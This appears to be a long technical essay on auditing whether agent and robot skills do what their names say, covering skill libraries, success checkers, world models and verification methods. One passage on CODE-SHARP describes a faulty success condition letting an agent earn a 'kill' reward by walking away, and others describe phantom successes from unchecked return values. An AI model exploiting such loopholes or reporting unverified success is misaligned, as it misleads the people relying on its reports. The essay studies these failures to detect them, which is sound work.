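A person can read these programs, which isn't true of a neural network's weights. It is tempting to conclude that reading the code settles whether the name is true. Here is a short skill for a robot in a building with motorised doors:

```python
def open_door(robot):
    """Open the door in front of the robot."""
    robot.send("door", "open")
    return "success"
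```

The function sends a command and returns "success" without reading the door's state. Unless the send call raises an error, the result is the same whether the door opens, was already open, is locked, or has a motor without power. The return value is a proxy signal, like the gripper command in RoboTwin's checkers. Readable code is an advantage because an engineer can spot this flaw in seconds, before the robot moves.

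Reading the code doesn't tell the engineer how often the flaw matters. The description is nearly always true in a building where the motors nearly always work, but false half the time in one where half the doors are locked. The engineer would also have to read the code behind the send call, because that code might wait for the door to reply. Such code can be long. *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) puts the interface that Minecraft agents of this kind commonly use at 13,000 lines.

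A better version would wait five seconds and return "success" only if the hinge sensor reads more than 60°. But it would still return "success" if somebody else had opened the door or if the sensor was stuck at 90°. The code shows what the function tests and which commands it sends, but someone has to run the function to find out what the door does.

### Why a false description does more harm in a library

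A manager that learns from returns finds out what each of its fixed options is worth, whatever its name, but an agent with a skill library usually picks a skill from its description before it has ever used it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* that, in the common format for agent skills, the agent first sees only the name and description, and the body loads once it has chosen the skill. If the description is false, the agent therefore often reads the body too late to correct the mistake.

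Errors also build up because new skills call old ones. Suppose a model writes a skill called leave_building that calls open_door three times, and each door opens 90% of the time. All three doors open in 0.9³ ≈ 73% of runs, but open_door returns "success" every time, so leave_building cannot detect the failures in the other 27%. If its first test happens to be a good run, leave_building joins the library too, and two named skills then rely on the same faulty line.

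*SKILL-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how the choice of skills affects an agent that carries out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. The agent succeeded in 71.9% of tasks when it retrieved skills by similarity of meaning alone. Adding each skill's written conditions for when it applies raised this to 89.1%, and using a language model to remove unsuitable skills raised it to 95.3%. These figures match 46, 57 and 61 tasks out of a validation batch of 64. During training, the language model judged 29.6% of the retrieved skills to be clearly inapplicable to the task. Some of these skills may have had accurate descriptions, so the result shows the effect of poorly matched skills rather than false descriptions.

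### What the newer systems store and what they train

These systems store different kinds of skills. CODE-SHARP stores programs that give rewards, and reinforcement learning trains a neural network to earn those rewards. *SkillForge* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) stores written advice, as do Ma and colleagues. In both, reinforcement learning trains the language model that reads the advice, while another language model writes and revises it. *ContractSkill* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) stores step-by-step procedures for websites and involves no training.

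| System | What a stored skill is | What reinforcement learning trains | How the system tests a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | A program that acts in the game | Nothing | A language model reads the state after a run |
| CODE-SHARP | A program that gives a reward | The policy that carries out the skills | A language model reads the code, then the policy must show progress |
| SkillForge | Written advice | The language model that calls and follows it | Success of whole tasks, then review by a language model |
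| Skill-V | Written advice with a scoring rubric | The language model that follows it | The rubric's verdicts against the success of whole tasks |
| ContractSkill | Web steps with conditions | Nothing | Checks on the page after each step and at the end |

### When the code is the reward

A CODE-SHARP program is readable, but it is closer to a specification than to a policy, because the weights of a neural network determine the behaviour. The program for crafting a stone pickaxe has a list of requirements and a success condition, which is that the player's inventory contains a stone pickaxe. If the player lacks wood, the program switches to the skill for mining wood, and if stone is missing, to the skill for mining stone. This continues until it reaches a skill whose requirements are all met. That skill's success condition supplies the reward, and an embedding of its name is part of the policy's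 input.

A language model proposes ten skills at a time. In a second prompt, it judges whether they are correct, feasible and new, and can approve up to two. A copy of the policy then trains with the new skills added, and a skill enters the library if its success rate rises by more than five percentage points. As with the 95% threshold in Montezuma's Revenge, the skill's own condition defines success, so an easily exploited loophole in that condition would help the skill pass.

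Bornemann and colleagues wrote a correct success condition by hand for each admitted skill. They ran each skill for at least 150 episodes and compared how often the handwritten and generated conditions registered success. In Craftax-Classic, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft, 9.6% of the admitted skills had a faulty condition, while the other two environments had none. All the faulty conditions were for killing monsters. They counted a monster as killed when it disappeared, but the game also removes monsters that are out of the player's sight. An agent could therefore earn the reward for killing a zombie by walking away from it. The audit compares totals, so it would miss a loophole that the trained policy never used.

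The main evaluation is a fair test of names, because for each of the game's 22 achievements it picks the discovered skill with the most similar name and scores it by whether the agent gets the achievement. The median success rate was 94.8%, compared with 15.8% for OMNI and 8.1% for ELLM, two earlier systems in which a language model also proposes the goals. The agent made an iron pickaxe in about 95% of attempts but defeated a zombie in only 13.5%, compared with 97.3% for ELLM and 86.3% for OMNI. The faulty conditions may be part of the reason, although Bornemann and colleagues don't make that connection. None of their ablations removes the judge or the progress test, so we can't tell from the high scores how much either check contributes.

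### Giving a skill credit for the whole task

SkillForge makes its agent call a skill explicitly before it can read the full text, which leaves a record of which skills the agent opened. Each time the agent calls skill s in an episode with outcome r (1 for success, 0 for failure), the system updates a running success rate

p ← αr + (1 − α)p,

where α sets how much the latest episode counts. Skills with a high value of

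(1 − p)(1 − 0.5^(n/h))

go to a language model for review, where n is the number of uses and h is a constant. The second factor keeps the score low until the skill has been used often enough to judge.

However, r describes the whole episode rather than the skill's effect on it. Suppose two skills each have 20 uses and h is 10, so the second factor is 0.75. The agent calls "look around first" only on easy tasks, where it doesn't help and the agent succeeds 90% of the time anyway. Its score is 0.1 × 0.75 ≈ 0.08. The agent calls "check the lock" only on hard tasks, where it raises success from 10% to 30%. Its score is 0.7 × 0.75 ≈ 0.53. The review will therefore start with "check the lock", even though it helps, and may never reach "look around first". The language model can still leave "check the lock" unchanged, so the damage depends on how well it reviews skills.

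Even this crude score seems to help. With a small model, SkillForge succeeded in 87.9% of ALFWorld tasks. That fell to 83.6% without the tracking of success rates and to 82.1% without the review. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, the corresponding figures were 44.6%, 36.3% and 39.3%. Without the explicit calls, the agent succeeded in 77.9% of ALFWorld tasks, slightly less than with no library at all (79.3%). Yang and colleagues also gave the small model's library to a larger model without further training. The larger model's success in ALFWorld rose from 26.4% with no skills to 32.9%, so at least some of the text was useful to a model that hadn't trained with it.

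### Fixing the meaning and revising the test

Skill-V separates a skill's stated meaning from the test of whether the agent carried it out. The meaning includes protected statements that every later version must copy exactly. The test is an executable rubric, a weighted list of things that should or shouldn't appear in the record of a run. The rubric may be too loose if it passes a run in which the task failed, or too strict if it fails a run in which the task succeeded. In either case, a language model proposes a change to the rubric.

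The change must pass a gate that replays stored runs with the old and new rubrics. The new rubric must not disagree with the task outcomes more often than the old one, reject more of the successful runs, or have lower balanced accuracy. One accepted revision relaxed a rule against repeating actions to apply to three identical actions in a row instead of two. The new version was better than the old one but still rejected two-thirds of the successful runs in the evidence.

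This design stops a revision from turning "open the door" into some other skill. It doesn't guarantee that the revised rubric still tests door opening, because the evidence is again the outcome of the whole task. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel and opens the door in all ten stored runs, but drops the parcel in four. The rubric "the hinge passes 60°" accepts all ten runs, so it disagrees with the outcome four times. Adding "the gripper holds the parcel" removes every disagreement and satisfies the gate's three measures, although it has nothing to do with doors. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that task outcomes don't show which skill caused a success or failure. They use disagreements only to decide what to revise, and they also require each criterion to relate to the skill's procedure, which might or might not rule out the parcel criterion.

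Without the gate, the system made 46 revisions, nine of which worsened at least one of the measures, and the agent succeeded in 75.0% of ALFWorld tasks. With the gate, the system made ten revisions and the agent succeeded in 95.3%. Ma and colleagues also took the fully trained model and changed only its library. It succeeded in 78.6% of tasks with no skills, 89.0% with the original library and 95.3% with the revised one. The version without the gate therefore did worse than a fully trained model with no skills. Its revised skills may have done harm, or its training may have gone less well, and the experiment doesn't show which.

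### Conditions on every step

ContractSkill checks each step of a skill instead of relying only on the whole task's outcome. A language model drafts a skill for a web task, and the system turns the draft into a structured object with preconditions, steps, postconditions and rules for recovering from errors. Each step specifies a page element, an action and what should be true afterwards. If the element is missing or the page doesn't change as expected, the system locates the failed step and makes a small repair there, such as correcting an argument or adding a missing condition. It keeps the repair only if doing so improves an overall score that rewards success and penalises long runs and large edits.

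On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, both models did worse with a skill they had just written than with no skill, and best with a repaired one. GLM-4.6V succeeded in 12.5% of tasks with no skill, 9.4% with an unrepaired skill and 28.1% with a repaired one. For Qwen3.5-Plus, the rates were 28.1%, 10.9% and 37.5%. Lu and colleagues describe 100 tasks and three runs, but 12.5% of 300 is 37.5, which is not a whole number of successes. All six rates fit counts out of 64, so the sample may have been smaller than described.

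The better evidence on the checks comes from MiniWoB, a set of simple web tasks.

| Method on MiniWoB | GLM-4.6V | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 61.5% | 56.5% |
| Skill without repair | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| Free rewriting after a failure | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| Repair without locating the failed step | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Repair with no limit on the edits | 68.5% | 70.5% |
| Full method | 77.5% | 81.0% |

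Rewriting the text after a failure was no better than leaving it unchanged, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain. Knowing which step failed accounts for 11 to 12.5 points.

Step checks can still be much weaker than the skill's description. The system fills in many of them from templates, and the template for a click checks whether the page changed. A skill described as "add the cheapest red mug to the basket" could click on the wrong mug and pass every such check. A benchmark's final check of the task would catch this, but a person who asks an agent to buy a mug usually hasn't written such a check. Lu and colleagues also note that pages that are visually ambiguous or change quickly are harder to verify.

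### Do agents follow the text, and does it help?

A skill stored as text has one more way to fail than a program, because the agent can read it and then do something else. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for handling PDF files, where the record of a run shows that the agent opened the instructions but not whether it followed them.

*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a project separate from SkillForge, tested eight agents on 842 office, technical and creative tasks built from published skills. Some of its criteria concern the finished work and others the process, such as whether the agent made a check that the skill calls for. Agents met the process criteria much less often, so an agent can evidently deliver the finished work without following the skill's procedure. Haiku 4.5, one of the weaker models, met all the process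 criteria on fewer than 3% of tasks.

Results also depend heavily on whether partial compliance counts. The agents met 70.0% to 85.7% of the individual criteria for finished work, but met all of them on only 12.6% to 40.9% of tasks. This is roughly what one would expect with several criteria per task, since an agent with an 85% chance of meeting each of six independent criteria would meet all six about 38% of the time. Supplying the skill raised the share of fully completed tasks by 19.2 points for Opus 4.8, the best agent, and by 5.8 points for Haiku 4.5. Li and colleagues derived the criteria partly by comparing a run that had the skill with one that didn't, which favours requirements where the skill makes a difference.

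The same text can also help one agent and hinder another. Cheng and colleagues ran 87 tasks with three language models in three agent programs, with and without the skills that came with each task. On 32 tasks, the skills raised the pass rate in some of the nine combinations of model and program and lowered it in others. In the records of the runs, agents struggled to carry out or adapt a recommended procedure they didn't need. Whether a description such as "fills in tax forms" is true of a skill may therefore depend on which agent uses it.

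The skill whose description best matches a task is not always the best choice. For the 23 tasks that came with a single skill, Cheng and colleagues compared that skill with up to five alternatives from public marketplaces. In 23% of cases, a skill further down the relevance ranking did better than the one at the top. Ranking the same skills by whether their text supports the operations the task requires, instead of by how well their descriptions match, gave a small improvement. The pass rate of the first choice rose by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points, or about one more task in 23.

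## How can a skill's name be checked against its behaviour?

An agent that chooses a skill by its description relies on somebody having compared that description with what the skill does. Several of the tests described so far make a narrower comparison. SimAudit finds states that a success checker gets wrong, the test by Luo and colleagues finds failures that a judge overrates before training starts, and Skill-V's replays compare a rubric with stored runs. These tests help engineers repair a specification. Checking the name also requires evidence about the skill's behaviour, and the evidence needed depends on which implication of the name is in doubt.

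The state of the world before and after a run may be enough to check a skill's outcome, but judging its manner requires knowing what happened during the run. Testing scope requires runs from many different starting states, and testing responsiveness requires substituting one label for another.

### Measuring where a skill can start and what it changes

Classical planning programs describe an action by its preconditions (what must be true before it) and its effects (what it changes). Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, give the example of an action named OpenDoor. Its preconditions are that the door is unlocked and closed, and its effect is that the door is no longer closed. A description written by hand may be as wrong as the name. Konidaris and colleagues instead had a robot estimate the preconditions and effects of its skills by running them.

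The robot had two arms and worked in a room with a cupboard, a cooler, a bottle and a switch for a light inside the cupboard. Its skills were hand-written programs. Over 167 runs, the researchers recorded depth images, the robot's position and its joint angles before and after each skill, along with which skills could start in each state. They then processed the records in four steps:

- Note which variables changed during each run.
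- Group the runs that changed the same variables and ended in similar states. If two groups started in similar states, merge them and treat their results as alternative outcomes, each with its own probability.
- Train a classifier to estimate the probability that the skill can start in a given state.
- Fit a probability distribution to the final values of the variables that changed.

The resulting rules referred to numbered symbols. To find out what "symbol5" meant, Konidaris and colleagues drew 200 samples from the states it stood for and averaged the pictures, which showed an open cupboard. The table gives some of the rules in words.

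| Skill's name | Learned precondition | Learned effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open cupboard | Robot at the cupboard, hands free, cupboard closed | Cupboard open |
| Close cupboard | Robot at the cupboard, hands free, cupboard open | Cupboard closed; in 24% of cases the light switch also ends up on |
| Open cooler | Robot at the cooler, hands free, cooler closed | Cooler open in 92% of cases, otherwise no change |
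| Pick up (at the cupboard) | Robot at the cupboard, hands free, cupboard open, light off, no bottle in the cooler | Robot holds the bottle in 94% of cases |

The rule for "open cupboard" fits its name well, and it is stronger evidence than a termination condition because it requires the cupboard to change from closed to open. A run that began with the cupboard already open would have changed nothing, so the procedure would have put it in a separate group. The 8% for the cooler reflects a real failure in one of 13 runs, when the robot pushed the lid so hard that it bounced shut again.

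The grouping step can also show that a name is too vague. In a computer game that Konidaris and colleagues used as an earlier test, the skill "interact" split into five groups. It could flip either of two handles in either direction, or use a key in a lock. A planner could not predict from the name "interact" alone which of these would happen.

A skill's name and its learned rule can disagree because the rule is wrong. According to one rule, driving to the cupboard has a 4% chance of flipping the light switch. Konidaris and colleagues traced this to image compression in a single run. The 24% chance that closing the cupboard turns on the light could be another error or a real side effect, and someone would have to watch the robot to find out. With about 14 runs per rule on average, one bad record can change a probability by several percentage points.

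The rule for picking up the bottle is accurate only in that room. It requires that the bottle not be in the cooler because the room's one bottle can only be in the cooler, the hand or the cupboard, so if it is in neither of the first two, it must be in the cupboard. If somebody put the bottle on the floor, the precondition would still hold but the skill would fail.

A planner can use these estimates without trusting the names at all. If E(s) is the probability density of the states in which "open door" ends, and I is the initiation set of "go through", the chance that the second skill can start after the first is

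∫ P(s ∈ I) E(s) ds.

Suppose the robot fits through the doorway only when the door is open more than 60°, and "open door" leaves it at 55° in three runs out of ten. The skill then has a 70% chance of opening the door far enough for the robot to get through.

This approach uses only the states before and after a run, so it tests the outcome but not the manner. It tests scope only partly, because the learned precondition describes where the robot's program permits the skill to start, which may include states where the skill will fail. It also can't detect anything that the recorded variables leave out, such as damage to the latch.

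The skills in the cupboard experiment were hand-written, so there was little reason to doubt their names. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) applies the same procedure to skills that a simulated agent learned for itself, where a check is more useful. But learned symbols don't always correspond to words. In *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations* (2022), individual symbols mix the positions of two plates, so a person has to look at combinations of symbols to tell where either plate is. The paper describes a skill named "blue clean to set" as ending with the blue plate in the clean position, where it started. This is presumably a mistake for the set position, but it shows that people can introduce errors when they translate symbols into words.

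### Describing runs without seeing the name

People who know a skill's name tend to see what the name leads them to expect. McDermott's advice to call a program G0034 was meant to prevent this, and an engineer can use the same idea to test a label. Observers who don't know the label watch recordings of the skill and write down what the robot did. Another person, also unaware of the labels, sorts the answers into categories. The engineer then compares each answer with the label that the robot received.

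Suppose a robot works in a room with a closed door, a box and a dirty table. The engineer records 20 runs for each of three labels, and the observers answer as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Label the robot received | Opens the door | Pushes the box | Wipes the table | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Open door" | 17 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| "Push box" | 2 | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| "Wipe table" | 12 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

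The first column shows that the robot opened the door in 31 runs, only 17 of which had the label "open door", so opening the door is partly what this robot does by default. The first row alone would make "open door" look like a good name, because the robot opened the door in 85% of the runs with that label. The table therefore tests whether the robot's behaviour changes with the label as well as whether it achieves the named outcome, provided that every scene allows all three actions.

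Free descriptions can also show how a skill does something. An observer might write "drives into the door until it gives way", a detail that a tick beside "opens the door" would hide. Observers should therefore write their descriptions before they see a list of categories.

The scene can still bias observers who describe recordings of a skill. An observer who sees a robot moving its arm near a door may write "opens the door" even if the latch never moves. Including recordings in which the robot fails or does nothing shows how often this happens. If two people describe each recording, their answers can be compared to see how much the descriptions depend on the observer.

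A vision-language model could describe thousands of runs cheaply, but its descriptions need checking against people's. The judges in the drawer experiment hardly distinguished the middle drawer from the top one, and a model describing runs could have the same weakness. The model also must not see the label. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) used the language model Gemini to divide demonstrations into steps, and gave it both the video and the task's instruction. Their prompt asked for steps "based only on task goal without examining the video", and Gemini used the video to find when each step ended. This was reasonable for their purpose, since they used only successful demonstrations and checked the annotations by hand. It would not work as a test of names, because the list of steps would be the same whatever the robot did.

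Blind description covers only recorded situations. It is also a poor way to find rare failures, because observers might have to watch hundreds of recordings to see one.

### What a proof about a sub-policy covers

No set of recordings covers every state in which a manager might call a skill, so a mathematical guarantee would be valuable. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, describe each skill c by a set of entry states I_c, a set of exit states F_c, a time limit T_c and a policy π_c. The skill meets its specification if

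P( reach F_c within T_c steps | start in s, follow π_c ) ≥ p_c for every s in I_c,

where p_c is the required probability of success.

For any two skills, the exit states of one must also lie either entirely inside or entirely outside the entry states of the other. This ensures that the same skills are available next wherever in F_c a skill stops.

Neary and colleagues prove that if every skill meets its specification, the agent can combine the skills in a way that meets the specification for the whole task. In one of their examples, an agent must cross a labyrinth without touching lava, with a success probability of at least 0.95, and each skill crosses one room. If a route has five rooms and each skill succeeds with probability at least p from every entry state, the whole route succeeds with probability at least p⁵. Each skill therefore needs

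p ≥ 0.95^(1/5) ≈ 0.99.

The bound p holds from every entry state, including whichever one the previous skill reached, so this calculation doesn't require failures to be independent.

The requirement can differ between rooms. An optimisation program chooses the required probabilities along with the route. If training can't reach the required level in one room, the program lowers its estimate for that skill and searches for a better plan. In the experiments, the agent avoided difficult rooms and did not train skills it didn't need. Neary and colleagues also reused trained skills in a new environment. Their algorithm correctly predicted that its plan would meet the specification before the agent had taken any steps there.

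The guarantee depends on each skill meeting its specification and on the agent stopping as soon as it reaches an exit state, neither of which the theorem establishes. Neary and colleagues use sampled runs to estimate whether each skill meets its specification. When the agent can't observe the full state, they assume that some mechanism detects when it has reached an exit state. On a real robot, that mechanism would be something like a success checker or a learned judge, which can make the errors described earlier.

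Even if both assumptions hold, the proof doesn't show that the skill's name is accurate. If F_c is the set of states in which the hinge is past 60°, the theorem can guarantee only that the hinge will pass 60° with a certain probability. That guarantee would hold whatever the skill was called, and a robot that rams the door would satisfy it.

A designer can write a specification that covers more of what the skill's name implies. Neary and colleagues point out that rules about the order of events can be turned into conditions on reaching certain states, if the state also records what has already happened. For example, the designer could require the handle to turn before the hinge moves, and the proof would then cover part of how the door is opened. A person would still have to judge whether the full list of conditions amounts to opening a door.

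*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes proving that a skill stored as text or code uses only its declared capabilities, such as reading files or connecting to a network. A skill named "fill in the tax form" could pass this check and still fill in the form incorrectly.

### Checking an action before the robot takes it

An engineer can also check each action against its label while the robot is working. Wu and colleagues did this with a vision-language-action model that writes a short plan before it acts. Given the task of putting soup and butter in a basket, the model might write that it will pick up the soup, but then reach for the cream cheese. On familiar tasks with the smallest training set, the written plans were always correct, so most failures came from the actions.

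One method checks a robot's planned actions against a written step before the robot carries them out. A model generates ten candidate sequences of actions for the step, and a simulator predicts where each would lead. The vision-language model GPT-4o then receives the first image of the episode, the predicted final image and the written step, and decides whether the step is complete. The robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o accepts.

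On ten familiar tasks, the robot succeeded in 94% to 97% of runs, depending on the training data. On new combinations of familiar skills, such as putting into the basket two items that had never appeared together in an instruction, Wu and colleagues report gains of up to 15% over earlier work. With an unfamiliar camera position and background, success fell to 45%, but this was over 17% better than the next-best method. Success rose with the number of candidates, though each extra candidate helped less than the one before.

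The check can only choose among the actions that the policy proposes. Let q be the chance that a candidate does what the written step says, a the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and f the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. If the candidates are independent and the robot carries out the first one accepted, the chance that it does the right thing is

qa / ( qa + (1 − q)f ).

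With q = 0.3, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten candidates is correct. But if a = 0.95 and f = 0.1, the accepted candidate is correct only about 80% of the time. If the policy ignores its labels so completely that q is 0, no verifier can make its behaviour correct, but a good one will reveal the problem by rejecting all ten candidates.

This method mainly tests the outcome of the next step. GPT-4o doesn't see what happens between the two images, so it would accept a robot that knocked the butter off the table and put it back. Wu and colleagues also warn that the verifier makes mistakes when objects hide one another or when success depends on fine details of the grip.

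### When the prediction is too hopeful

Wu and colleagues used copies of the simulator to predict outcomes, so the predictions were very accurate. A robot in a physical kitchen would instead need a detailed digital replica of the kitchen or a world model, which is a network trained to predict what will happen after a given sequence of actions.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found that current world models are bad at predicting failure. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations from the LIBERO benchmark, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early, and ran the altered actions to see which still succeeded. One world model outputs a value for each sequence of actions, and they counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. After further training on the benchmark's official data, this model predicted success for 80%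 of the 484 sequences that had failed and failure for 31% of the 1,196 that had succeeded, so it was no better than chance at telling the two apart.

At these rates, with q = 0.3, a = 0.69 and f = 0.80, the formula implies that the candidate accepted by a run-time check would be correct 27% of the time, slightly less often than a candidate picked at random. This is only an illustration, because altered demonstrations may differ from the mistakes a policy makes.

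Xu and colleagues suggest an explanation similar to the problem with instructions and scenes. A set of demonstrations usually contains only one sequence of actions for each starting situation, so a model can fit the data without learning what a different sequence would have done.

The repair adds the altered sequences and their real outcomes to the training data. In the main comparison, the repaired model predicted success for 30% of failures, down from 80%, but predicted failure for 38% of successes, up from 31%. At these rates, the accepted candidate in the example would be correct 47% of the time. Three other repaired models predicted success for a larger share of failures, up to 43%.

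A world model can have a low rate of false optimism and still predict poorly. On LIBERO's suite of long tasks, the same model gave low values to nearly everything, so it predicted success for only 2.5% of failures but also predicted failure for over 99% of successes. The repair made almost no difference there.

Xu and colleagues also tested a video-predicting world model on a physical arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down. They scored each prediction by whether it looked more like the recorded success or the recorded failure. In two evaluations with 15 failures each, a model trained further only on successes produced success-like predictions for 27 of the 30 failures. Two repaired models did so for 10 and 12 of the 30. If a robot checked its actions with even the better repaired model, the model would still often predict success for a failing grasp.

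### Finding false successes afterwards

After a run, the robot no longer needs to predict the outcome, but it may lack the sensors to judge what happened. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) asked whether joint sensors alone can detect phantom successes, which Bedi calls false successes.

The study used two simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, passing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg in a socket. Bedi caused failures by shifting the objects slightly and changing their friction, and for each task kept 500 runs that the robot's own check had marked as successful. The simulator showed that 47.6% of the cube runs and 31.8% of the peg runs had failed.

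Bedi then trained two kinds of detector to find these failures. One used 39 statistics about the speed of the arm's joints, and the other used the object's position and size in the final camera image.

| Task and detector | False successes detected | True successes wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, joint sensors | 97% | 3% |
| Cube, camera | 99% | 1% |
| Peg, joint sensors | 65% | 19% |
| Peg, camera | 94% | 1% |

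If the peg results held for all 500 runs, cleaning the records with the joint-sensor detector would leave a set in which about 17% of the runs were still failures. With the camera detector, it would be about 3%.

Bedi warns that the joint-sensor results are too optimistic. In the cube task, failures changed the load on the arm, so they were ordinary failures that a loose check had missed. The differences in joint speed were only about one part in a thousand, and the simulator added no sensor noise, which would probably hide them on a real robot. The peg result depends partly on the scripted controller, which knew the peg's true position and adjusted the arm's path to it. The study used one random seed and tested each detector on 150 runs.

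For "open door", this suggests pointing a camera at the door instead of relying on the arm's joint readings. But Bedi kept only runs marked as successful, so this kind of study can't find a skill that does what its name says but is recorded as a failure. Both detectors also learned from the simulator's record of what happened. With a physical robot, a person would have to supply that record.

### An audit of "open door"

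Since each method leaves out at least one of the name's promises, an audit has to combine several.

| Method | What it can test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned preconditions and effects | Outcome, and part of scope | Manner, and anything the recorded variables leave out |
| Blind description | Outcome and manner; responsiveness if the scenes allow several actions | Rare failures and situations that nobody recorded |
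| Proof about a sub-policy | The outcome and scope written into the specification | Whether the specification matches the name |
| Run-time check | Outcome of the next step | Events between the two images, and errors in prediction |
| Detection of false successes | Outcome of runs recorded as successful | Manner, and successes recorded as failures |
| Label substitution | Responsiveness | Labels and scenes outside the test |

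Suppose an engineer wants to audit the "open door" skill of the robot with arms and wheels. Before running anything, she defines the name to mean that the door was shut at the start, the robot itself moved it past 60°, and it is still open a few seconds later. She then runs the skill from 100 starting states taken from records of when the manager calls it. After each run, a person who doesn't know whether the skill reported success watches the video and decides whether the robot opened the door.

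The skill meets its termination condition in 90 of the 100 trials and times out in the other 10.

| | Robot opened the door | Robot did not open the door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill reports success | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Skill times out | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

Two ratios describe how well the report matches the name. Precision is the share of reported successes that are real, 72/90 = 80%. Recall is the share of real successes that the skill reports, 72/77 ≈ 94%. The skill's log shows a success rate of 90%, but the true rate is 77%. The 13-point difference is the 18 phantom successes minus the 5 silent failures. If the engineer had examined only the 90 reported successes, she could have calculated the precision but not the recall.

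With 90 reported successes, the precision is still uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 87%.

Observers can also use the same recordings to check the skill's manner and scope. Suppose they note that the robot used the handle in 54 of the 72 real successes. A person who understands "open door" to mean "by the handle" would accept only 54 of the 90 reported successes, or 60%. Suppose also that 60 of the trials used ordinary doors and 40 used doors with a strong spring, and that the robot opened 57 of the ordinary doors and 20 of the sprung ones. The overall success rate of 77% would hide the difference between 95% on ordinary doors and 50% on sprung ones.

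None of these trials shows whether the robot responds to the words. The engineer puts a box beside the closed door, where it never stood during training, and runs 50 trials with the label "push box". She counts a violation whenever the robot opens the door instead. She also counts how often it pushes the box, because a robot that did nothing, or went to the box's usual place, would commit no violations even though it wasn't responding to the label.

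Suppose she sees no violations. If the true violation rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in 50 is (1 − p)^50. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing this result satisfies

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

The trials therefore rule out rates above about 6% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. To rule out rates above 1%, she would need 299 trials without a violation. Fifty trials from almost the same starting state would be weaker evidence than this calculation implies, because the robot might repeat the same behaviour each time.

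Errors that look small for one skill become large in a plan. If a plan uses five skills that each succeed 90% of the time, and their failures are independent, the whole plan succeeds in

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

of runs. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere from 50%, if no two skills ever fail in the same run, to 90%, if they always fail together.

A planner that relied on the log for "open door" would assume a 90% success rate. If all five skills in a plan had equally misleading logs and a true success rate of 77%, and their outcomes were independent, the plan would succeed in 0.77⁵ ≈ 27% of runs. Retrying would not help much, because the robot can retry only when it detects a failure. The skill reported failure in only 5 of the 23 trials in which it did not open the door. In the other 18, the planner would move on to "go through" even if the door was still shut.
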